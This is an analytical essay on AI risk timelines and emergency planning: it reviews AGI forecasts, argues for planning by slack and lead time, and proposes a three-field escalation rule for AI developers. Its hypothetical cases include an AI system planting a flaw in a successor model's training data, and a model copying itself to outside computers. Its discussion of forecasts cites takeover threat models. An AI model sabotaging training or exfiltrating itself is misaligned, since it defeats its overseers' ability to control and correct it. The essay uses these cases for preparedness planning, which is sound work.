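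The best-known recent median forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute surveyed AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

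The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. When that chance is included, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), 40% by 2050, and 50% only in the late 2050s.

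If a defence takes five years to build and must be in place before AGI arrives, a planner at the end of 2026 who uses the 2050 median would calculate 19 years of slack (24 minus five). But if the 20% chance by 2039 is spread evenly over 13 years, there is about an 8% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2031, before the defence is finished, even if work starts immediately.

Waiting a year would raise the chance of being too late from about 8.2% to 9.8%. If AGI arriving without the defence would cost $100 billion, the delay would add about $1.6 billion to the expected loss. The planner can compare that figure with whatever waiting would save, without using the median.

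The 8% figure depends on the assumption that the probability is spread evenly. If experts thought AGI almost impossible before 2035, the figure would be close to zero and waiting a year would add little risk. Forecasters could avoid this guesswork by publishing probabilities for the next two, five and ten years alongside the median.

Using the arrival of AGI as the deadline could also mislead the planner. A weaker system might already help somebody make a pathogen, and a developer could have AGI internally before selling it. The survey date is when most panellists would agree that AGI has arrived, which could be later still.

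According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This forecast is closer to what a planner needs because it includes a harm, a minimum probability and a period. A risk of exactly 10%, spread evenly over the decade, would be the 1.05% a year calculated above.

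GDN Online reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about later ones that might improve themselves. Hubinger therefore seems to expect the risk to rise at some point in the decade, but didn't specify when. Hubinger also didn't explain how extinction would happen, so a planner can't tell which defence to build.

Hubinger also addressed lead time, which forecasters rarely do. He said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to have one. Planners can't calculate the latest safe date to start work when the lead time is unknown and the deadline is uncertain, but they have reason to start early if the method still has to be invented.

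At the hazards in the table, the models' forecast on the dashboard is about a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies in the same decade. Hubinger's figure is at least five times as high, even though it is for human extinction.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023, superforecasters and experts debated and revised their predictions. They made their last revisions in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given date that AGI exists.

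| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The groups look fairly close on 2100, but the AI experts gave AGI by 2030 a 9% chance, nine times the superforecasters' estimate. Only five AI experts answered, so their estimate is weak. For a government whose response would take eight years, the disagreement about 2030 was the one that mattered. The superforecasters in the 2026 survey implied about a 40% chance by 2047. They answered a different question, but they seem to have expected AGI considerably sooner than the earlier superforecasters did.

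Nobody can score these forecasts for 2050 yet, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many shorter-term forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts were more accurate, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but his forecasts were still mostly too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July.

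The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

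A single surprise like this doesn't prove that a 7% forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 7% chance should happen about once in 14 cases. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence of bias, but they aren't fully independent, because one mistake about the pace of AI would make forecasts of test scores, revenue and mathematics too slow. Todd attributes many of his errors to such a mistake. He had guessed that progress would fall between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but it stayed on the faster one.

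A forecaster who is wrong about test scores also isn't necessarily as wrong about danger. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark results and still disagree by decades about human-level AI because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of it. Todd's comparison is a good reason to raise estimates of the chance of powerful AI within the next few years, but it doesn't give the chance that such AI will kill anyone.

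### "It is far off, so it can wait"

As the pathogen case showed, this inference works only if the response is quick enough. "Far off" also often summarizes a wide range of dates. A forecast with a median of 2050 still includes some chance of arrival in 2031. A government can reasonably wait if the chance of an early arrival is very small, or if it will learn enough by waiting to justify the added risk. It can sensibly put off an expensive measure for a long time if the measure might prove unnecessary, while starting cheap preparations for an early arrival now.

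### "The date slipped, so the danger was exaggerated"

AI 2027, a scenario from the research group AI Futures Project, depicted AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They calculated that at this pace the transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

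The slower pace gave governments more time but did not change how much harm superintelligence could do. Forecast dates can also become earlier again. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* covers the published forecasts of several people with good track records. Nearly all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, but everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A government that had cancelled its preparations in 2025 would have lost part of the time it needed in 2026.

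When a predicted disaster does not happen, that can be evidence against the danger, and the evidence is stronger if the forecast was more confident. Suppose an official thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary and that, if real, it has a 10% chance of striking within ten years, spread evenly. After five years without a disaster, the official should still put the chance that the danger is real at about 49%, because a real danger would have about a 95% chance of not striking in that time. If the forecast had instead given a real danger a 90% chance of striking within those five years, the official's estimate should fall from 50% to about 9%.

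People who repeatedly predict near-certain disaster within the next year deserve less trust each time it doesn't happen. The absence of a disaster should only slightly reduce trust in someone who warned of a 10% chance over a decade.

### "It may come soon, so it is too late for policy"

This third inference spread in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Hashim and colleagues describe people in AI safety who have given up on a policy solution because they expect AI to begin building its own successors very soon. The journalist Kelsey Piper objected that if legislation were impossible, the only option left would be to persuade AI companies to slow down voluntarily, which Piper called "a terrible plan".

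The inference treats a possible early date as a certain one. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks there is perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues as it is. Most people would find that alarming, but it also leaves a two-thirds chance that a measure taking effect in a year will be in time. The next table counts from late November 2026 and assumes that, in each year superintelligence has not already arrived, the chance of it arriving stays at one third. The lead times are invented, except the one for an ordinary California law.

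| Response | Time until it takes effect | Chance that it comes before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 1 month | 97% |
| State law that takes effect on signing | 5 months | 84% |
| Ordinary California law passed in 2027 | 13 months | 64% |
| International treaty | 5 years | 13% |

The pessimists have a strong case about the treaty but a weak one about the emergency order. The treaty would still probably help in the 13% of cases where it came first. A government might also use a faster measure to gain time while it negotiates a treaty.

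Governments can partly choose how soon a law takes effect. California bills usually take effect the following January, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Legislators can avoid that wait by adding an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or by attaching the measure to the budget. The governor can use an executive order or emergency powers.

In early December 2026, California's leaders were trying to change both the lead time and the window. Governor Newsom planned an executive order that would let agencies prepare to carry out new AI rules before legislators had passed them, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). That would shorten the lead time. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports on a bill that would set "speed limits"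 on AI development, which would lengthen the window.

Laws passed in a hurry may be badly drafted. But it is too late for policy only if every available measure would take effect after the window closes, and nobody has shown that for a window of such uncertain length.

### Present harms and extinction

The three inferences often come up in a long-running dispute about whether to focus on the harm AI is doing now or on the chance that it will destroy humanity. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial as an example of critics wanting to push the existential risk aside or into the distant future.

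The headline is partly an argument that present harms should be addressed before future ones because they come sooner. That argument holds if the response to the future harm can wait. Suppose a biased hiring system unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants a week, and a regulator can have it fixed in two weeks. The same regulator also has to approve safeguards that will take three years to build, against models due in three years. The regulator has to make both decisions now, and neither the nearness of the first harm nor the size of the second settles how to divide its staff between them.

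Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the dates. Some critics think extinction is too speculative to deserve much attention, which is a claim about likelihood and certainty. The UK House of Lords took a middle position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It called fears for human existence exaggerated but didn't rule out catastrophe, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. Because there may be no warning, a government can't plan to wait for one before acting. Forecasts also can't answer the article's question about whose safety the debate puts first, since people in poorer countries already suffer from AI-related disinformation.

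Critics also fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

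Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Belief in its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point increase could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

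In the second study, however, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the same adjustment. The larger third study instead found a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11. The experiments are fairly good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about present harms.

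The studies also show why it is useful to ask about likelihood and impact separately. After the first study, the researchers realised that their question about "capability" might mix the two, so they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it happened. Participants thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones but rated their impact about equally. Most people probably don't consider biased software as bad as human extinction, so a ten-point scale may be too short to register the difference. The researchers did not ask how soon anyone should act.

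The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading headlines, but critics often worry about the effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the findings do not settle whether talk of extinction shifts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator with ten inspectors can care equally about both dangers and still have to decide where to send the inspectors.

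### Institutions and sudden change

How soon AI causes harm depends partly on how fast society adopts it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. They give the example of medicine, where new treatments still have to go through years of clinical trials even if AI designs drugs much faster.

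They consider AI important, and an earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect models to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their own first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

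Todd's comparison gives this view some support. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there haven't been any, even though the models improved much faster than forecasters had predicted.

Slow institutions affect both sides of the slack calculation. They delay harms that depend on wide adoption, such as mass unemployment, which gives governments longer to prepare. But they also delay the preparations, because passing a law or retraining a workforce takes years. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which would make preparation faster. Slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse, because a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital without waiting for institutions to adopt it.

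People who expect a sudden change reply that sufficiently capable AI could get around these bottlenecks or act before they matter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better. Such a takeover might begin inside a developer's own systems, before most institutions had adopted the technology.

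This reply is weakest where it moves from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. Tadepalli (2026), who had broadly confirmed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they are evidence only about the automation of AI research. A shortage of data from other fields could hold up progress there, and METR's report didn't examine that possibility. Tadepalli seems right on this point, because the evidence for faster AI research is much stronger than the evidence that superintelligence will follow within months.

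A planner can weigh both views without deciding which is right. Suppose the planner gives a 70% chance to the slow view, under which the probability of superintelligence by the end of 2027 is 1%, and a 30% chance to the sudden view, under which it is 50%. The combined probability is about 16% (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5), and nearly all of it comes from the sudden view, which the planner thinks is probably wrong. A 16% probability is enough to justify preparing an emergency shutdown procedure now, even for someone who expects to spend the next 20 years reforming hospitals and schools.

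## An escalation rule with separate severity and urgency fields

Information technology (IT) departments already use separate fields to record how bad a problem is and how soon someone must fix it. Their experience is a useful starting point for an AI escalation rule, partly because it shows how easily the two fields merge again.

### The impact and urgency matrix in IT

The usual version of this rule comes from ITIL, a set of guides to running IT services. In the *ITILV3 Glossary* (2011), impact is an incident's effect on the business, and urgency is how soon that effect will become significant. A fault that will do great damage, but only at the end of the financial year, has high impact and low urgency. Staff combine the two ratings into a priority, which sets a deadline, such as 12 hours for Priority 2. According to *BenchIMP* (2024), a paper on assessing incident management, other standards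 such as ISO 27035 also sort incidents by impact and urgency.

ITIL's urgency leaves out the time a repair takes. If the financial year ends in four months and the repair takes five, the work should have started a month ago, but the fault still looks far from urgent. *Define a priority lookup rule for incidents*, from the software company ServiceNow, comes closer to slack by defining urgency as how long staff can delay resolving an incident before the business suffers significantly.

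The matrix discards some of what staff have recorded. In ServiceNow's standard table, high impact with medium urgency and medium impact with high urgency both become "2 - High". ServiceNow's *Priority matrix for root cause analysis* gives deadlines instead of priority labels, which is more useful. However, a safety problem that staff mark "deferred" gets 30 days, the same as any other deferred problem.

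The urgency field also tends to turn into a second severity field. UC Irvine's *Urgency Levels* describes urgency as the time before the business feels the impact, but distinguishes the levels by how badly a service is failing and how much money or reputation is at risk. The Illinois technology department's *Incident Management Guidelines* also grade urgency by disruption, and call the combined priority "the main indicator of severity". They give an incident that affects one executive the same impact rating as one that affects an entire agency. Some software teams don't have a separate urgency field. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a research review, describes severity ratings that cover both the potential impact and the urgency of the repair.

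There is little evidence that the matrix improves results. The University of Alaska's *Enterprise Service Management Priority Matrix* argues that a fixed matrix stops overloaded teams from "cherry picking" the work they like, but it offers this as advice and does not measure the effect. Records from the Dutch bank Rabobank do show that a large service desk can routinely fill in both fields. IT practice is therefore much stronger evidence that two fields are workable than that they lead to better decisions.

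### Existing AI emergency plans

AI emergency planners have mostly developed severity scales. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by severity, and Stix and colleagues plot severity against persistence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes a loss-of-control warning framework with five severity levels, meant to help policymakers see when to pause and intervene. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building on China's emergency management system.

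*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) is about detecting and preparing for "time-sensitive" threats to American national security. But a plan for urgent threats need not include a way to rank them by urgency, and none of these proposals has made the IT matrix's pair of ratings a standard for AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds even for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

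### Building the rule

The following example rule for an AI developer is assembled from existing practice. Nobody has adopted it, and its numbers are invented except where noted. It has three fields.

**Severity** determines who decides and how much the response may cost. ITIL calls referring a problem to more senior people "hierarchic escalation". It distinguishes this from "functional escalation", which passes a problem to people with more expertise, as when a minor fault is hard to diagnose.

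| Severity | Harm if it happens | Who decides | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Repairable losses under $1 million | Staff on duty | $10,000 |
| 2, serious | Larger losses, or lasting harm to a few people | Head of department | $1 million |
| 3, severe | Any death, or lasting harm to many people | Chief executive | $100 million |
| 4, catastrophic | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage | Chief executive and board | None fixed |

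The figures for level 4 come from California's SB 53, but the assessor adds up all harm from one cause instead of counting each incident separately. To judge whether a harm is lasting, the assessor can use four tests from Gomez and colleagues: whether people can contain it, regain control, restore the technical systems, and return society to its earlier state.

The cost limit is only a ceiling, and a response still has to be worth its cost.

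**Urgency** determines the deadline. The assessor records the slack in hours, days, months or years, and names the response it applies to. The decision is due when half the slack is used up, leaving the other half as a margin for error. If the slack is zero or negative, the decision is due at once, and the people in charge must also look for a faster response or a way to gain time.

**Certainty** determines how quickly people must be able to undo the first step. If the evidence is weak, such as one unverified alarm, they must be able to undo it within a day. If several signs make the harm probable, they must be able to undo it within a month. If the evidence is confirmed, there is no time limit. Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers are a precedent, since they are designed to be reset quickly.

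Four provisions complete the rule:

- **Automatic action.** As with American phone alerts, a case has to reach a minimum on every field: severity 3, slack measured in hours, and probable harm. Software may then pause the system without waiting for a person.
- **Unknown values.** Staff may enter "unknown", but the rule then assumes severity 3, two days of slack and weak evidence. A case about which nobody knows anything therefore reaches the chief executive within a day and permits only an easily reversible step. Staff must replace each "unknown" with an estimate within 24 hours.
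- **Reassessment.** Someone reviews the record when a quarter of the slack has gone, and at least every six months. If no slack is left, the first review is within a week. Microsoft has a similar practice in its guidance on AI incidents, which calls for watch periods with explicit criteria for closing a case.
- **Absent decision-makers.** If the right person can't decide in time, the most senior person available takes a reversible step and the right person reviews it afterwards. Stanford University IT's *Change Urgency and Timing* allows retroactive approval of critical changes for the same reason.

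Stanford gives change requests low urgency and normal timing by default. That is sensible for routine changes, most of which can wait, but it would be dangerous for reports of possible AI incidents, because a report that nobody understood would be handled last.

### Five cases

The severity-only rule used for comparison has the same four levels and decision-makers but gives each level a fixed deadline of 30 days for level 1, 14 for level 2, seven for level 3 and one for level 4. Both rules count possible harm. A rule that counted only harm that had already occurred would not rate the stolen weights, the sabotage or the future capability.

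| Case | Severity | Slack | Certainty | Three-field deadline | Severity-only deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no known harm | 4 | 30 days | Probable | 15 days | 1 day |
| Small fraud in progress | 1 | 50 minutes | Confirmed | 25 minutes | 30 days |
| Slow psychological harm | 3 | Does not apply | Probable | 7 days | 7 days |
| Sabotage with later effects | 4 | 60 days | Weak | 30 days | 1 day |
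| Capability due in a year, safeguards in 18 months | 4 | Minus 6 months | Probable | At once | 1 day |

Suppose thieves have just finished copying a model's weights. As in the earlier theft example, they need 120 days to turn the model against hospitals, and the hospitals need 90 days to prepare. The developer has confirmed the theft from its logs, but the attack is only probable. The board has up to 15 days to decide on help for the hospitals, and the first step must be reversible. For example, the developer could warn the hospitals privately and pay for extra security staff, who can stop work if the stolen copy turns out to be unusable.

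The severity-only rule would bring the matter to the board sooner, which would be better if the board had no other work. But it wouldn't show that the window for stopping the theft has closed while the hospitals' window is still open, so the board could spend its first meeting on the wrong response.

**Small fraud.** The staff on duty close the swindler's account within 25 minutes, without asking a manager. Under the severity-only rule, they could leave it open for 30 days. At one victim an hour, 720 people would lose a total of $144,000 in that time. Of the five cases, this least severe one shows the largest practical difference between the rules.

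**Slow psychological harm.** In the earlier chatbot example, an update caused 20,000 more users a week to show signs of a mental health crisis, and a fix would take two weeks. Ongoing harm has no final deadline from which to calculate slack, so the rule also needs to require a decision within seven days after a monitored rate passes its tolerance.

The chief executive might first restore the chatbot's previous version, a step that is easy to reverse. If that took a day, about 2,900 extra cases would occur in the meantime, compared with 40,000 during the two weeks needed for the fix. If staff add the cases together, the severity-only rule has the same deadline, so the urgency field makes no difference here.

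**Sabotage.** An engineer finds one odd pattern in a successor model's training data, possibly a flaw that an AI system planted. The company plans to use the successor to help train another model in 90 days, and a repair would take 30 days. The board has 30 days to decide, with a review after 15. Until the board decides, staff can investigate and keep the successor out of other models' training, since they can reverse both steps within a day.

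Under the severity-only rule, the board would have to choose a response the next day. It might stop all training because of a pattern that turns out to be a formatting error, or dismiss the report because one pattern proves little. The certainty field lets it choose a reasonable response between those two.

**Future capability.** The safeguards will be six months late even if work starts today. The board has to approve the work at once and look for a way to close the gap, such as using a cruder filter or delaying the model by six months. If it can't meet today, the chief executive can start the design work and put the training run on hold.

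The severity-only rule is almost as fast here, but it would still give the board one day to decide if the safeguards took only six months, whereas the three-field rule would then allow three months.

If the three level 4 cases arrived together, the severity-only rule would send them all to the board the next day without indicating which to take first. If slack were also recorded, the board could begin with the future capability, then deal with the stolen weights, and wait for the engineers' findings on the sabotage.

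None of the five cases meets all the minimums for automatic action. A model that is copying itself to outside computers and will finish in ten minutes would meet them if a second monitor supported the first alarm. With only one unverified alarm, the software would have to wait for a person, who might respond too late. A developer could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a pause that causes very little disruption.

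### Nobody can estimate the window for a new danger

This objection is right about many AI threats. In the theft case, the thieves might need from 60 to 200 days, so the hospitals' slack would be between minus 30 and 110 days.

The assessor can record the range and set the deadline from its short end, which here would mean deciding at once. But a very wide range makes almost everything look urgent, so the assessor should also say what information would narrow it. Developers can estimate the lead time, one of the two numbers in the subtraction, fairly well because it depends on their own engineers and suppliers.

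Planners in other fields face the same problem. *AI Emergency Preparedness* draws on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing exactly what the threat will be or when it will come. A severity-only rule has the problem too, because its designer has guessed the windows in advance by giving every level 4 case one day. But when a danger is so new that any estimate would be arbitrary, the urgency field adds little beyond its default.

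### Urgent small matters will crowd out grave slow ones

People favour tasks that seem about to expire, and a visible deadline could make this worse. The rule protects the board's time by sending small matters to the staff on duty, but it doesn't protect the engineers' time. If 48 small frauds arrive each day and each takes ten minutes, they fill one engineer's eight-hour day, and an engineer who was supposed to build the pathogen safeguards will never start on them.

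A developer therefore has to reserve some people for level 3 and level 4 work and accept that staff will miss some deadlines for minor cases. When two deadlines conflict, the harm from delay is a better guide than the dates. An hour's delay on the fraud costs $200, and a developer can accept that loss to keep the safeguards on schedule. Without reserved staff, this objection would be a good reason to prefer the severity-only rule.

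### Staff or firms will shade the fields

People who want help have a reason to exaggerate their problem. ITSM.tools' *How to Reduce the Number of High-Priority Incident Tickets* notes that users usually consider their own IT problem a high priority. A developer that wants to avoid an expensive halt has a reason to understate the problem, and could describe strong evidence as "weak" or a short window as long.

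One defence is to have different people report a problem and rate it. Rabobank's *Quick reference BPI Challenge 2014* (2014) explains that service desk agents rate impact and urgency using set questions and default values. Thaler, Knoch and colleagues (2014), in *ITIL Process and Impact Analysis at Rabobank ICT*, counted an incident as major if it had one of the top two ratings for impact, urgency and priority. Only 0.8% qualified, so agents evidently weren't marking everything as critical. The figure doesn't show whether they underrated some incidents.

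Three fields give people more places to distort a record, but they also make the distortions easier to find. A reviewer can't easily disprove a rating of "level 3", but can check a claim that a safeguard takes six months against the last safeguard, which may have taken nine.

Outsiders have a harder time checking a developer's assessment. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes crisis simulations with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials had to rely on a fictional developer's own account of its model, and couldn't assess the risk with confidence. Even with separate severity and urgency fields, governments would need their own technical staff or independent evaluators to check such an account.

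### More fields mean slower decisions

Filling in three fields takes longer than filling in one, and even a short delay matters in a ten-minute emergency. Staff can avoid most of the delay by estimating slack first. If slack is very short and a minor, reversible step is available, they take the step and complete the record later. They also need permission in advance to act this way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says effective response depends on clear authority to take disruptive actions, such as pausing a model's further training or disabling an application.

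Software can help with routine cases. *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets* (2025) describes a project to predict a ticket's impact and urgency automatically, partly because manual sorting causes delays and bias. Such software learns from past tickets, so it would be much less reliable for a new kind of AI incident.

Responding without an agreed rule can take longer than filling in the form. In the European exercises, officials without clear triggers spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Chatham House, a policy institute, similarly warns that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis. But this evidence supports having triggers, which a severity-only rule also has. A trial would need to test whether the extra fields save more time than they take.

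### Comparing the two rules in a trial

Gomez and colleagues recommend testing their criteria in tabletop exercises, in which people from different organisations talk through a simulated crisis. Shamir and colleagues have already used this format, casting 15 to 20 officials as cabinet members in each session. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the same AI crisis scenario with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council.

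To compare the two rules, researchers would randomly assign each team to one of them and give all teams the same training and number of staff. Every team would receive the same reports over a simulated week. The researchers would set each case's true severity, window and lead time beforehand and hide them from the teams.

The main measure should be how much preventable harm each team prevents. Researchers should also record:

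- how often teams under-triage and over-triage, especially in the gravest cases
- how long they take to begin a first response
- how much they spend on steps that they later reverse
- how many hours of senior people's time they use
- how closely different teams agree on each field

The trial would have to be fairly large. If teams respond in time to 50% of cases under the severity-only rule and 70% under the three-field rule, researchers would need about 90 decisions under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Decisions by the same team tend to be alike, which raises the number needed. With ten cases per team and a correlation of 0.1 between a team's decisions, researchers would need about 18 teams for each rule.

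The choice of cases could decide the result. A designer who likes the urgency field could fill the week with small emergencies and slow catastrophes, the cases where the field helps most. People who don't know which rules are being tested should write the cases, and the mix should resemble real incident records. Researchers should report separately on cases where severity and urgency are both high or both low, since the extra fields may only slow teams down in those cases.

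Such an exercise would test whether people use information about time well, but not whether they can estimate it. To test that second ability, researchers could give assessors the early evidence from past incidents, ask them to estimate the window and the lead time, and compare their estimates with what happened. If the estimates were little better than guesses, a developer would do better to use the severity-only rule with short deadlines.
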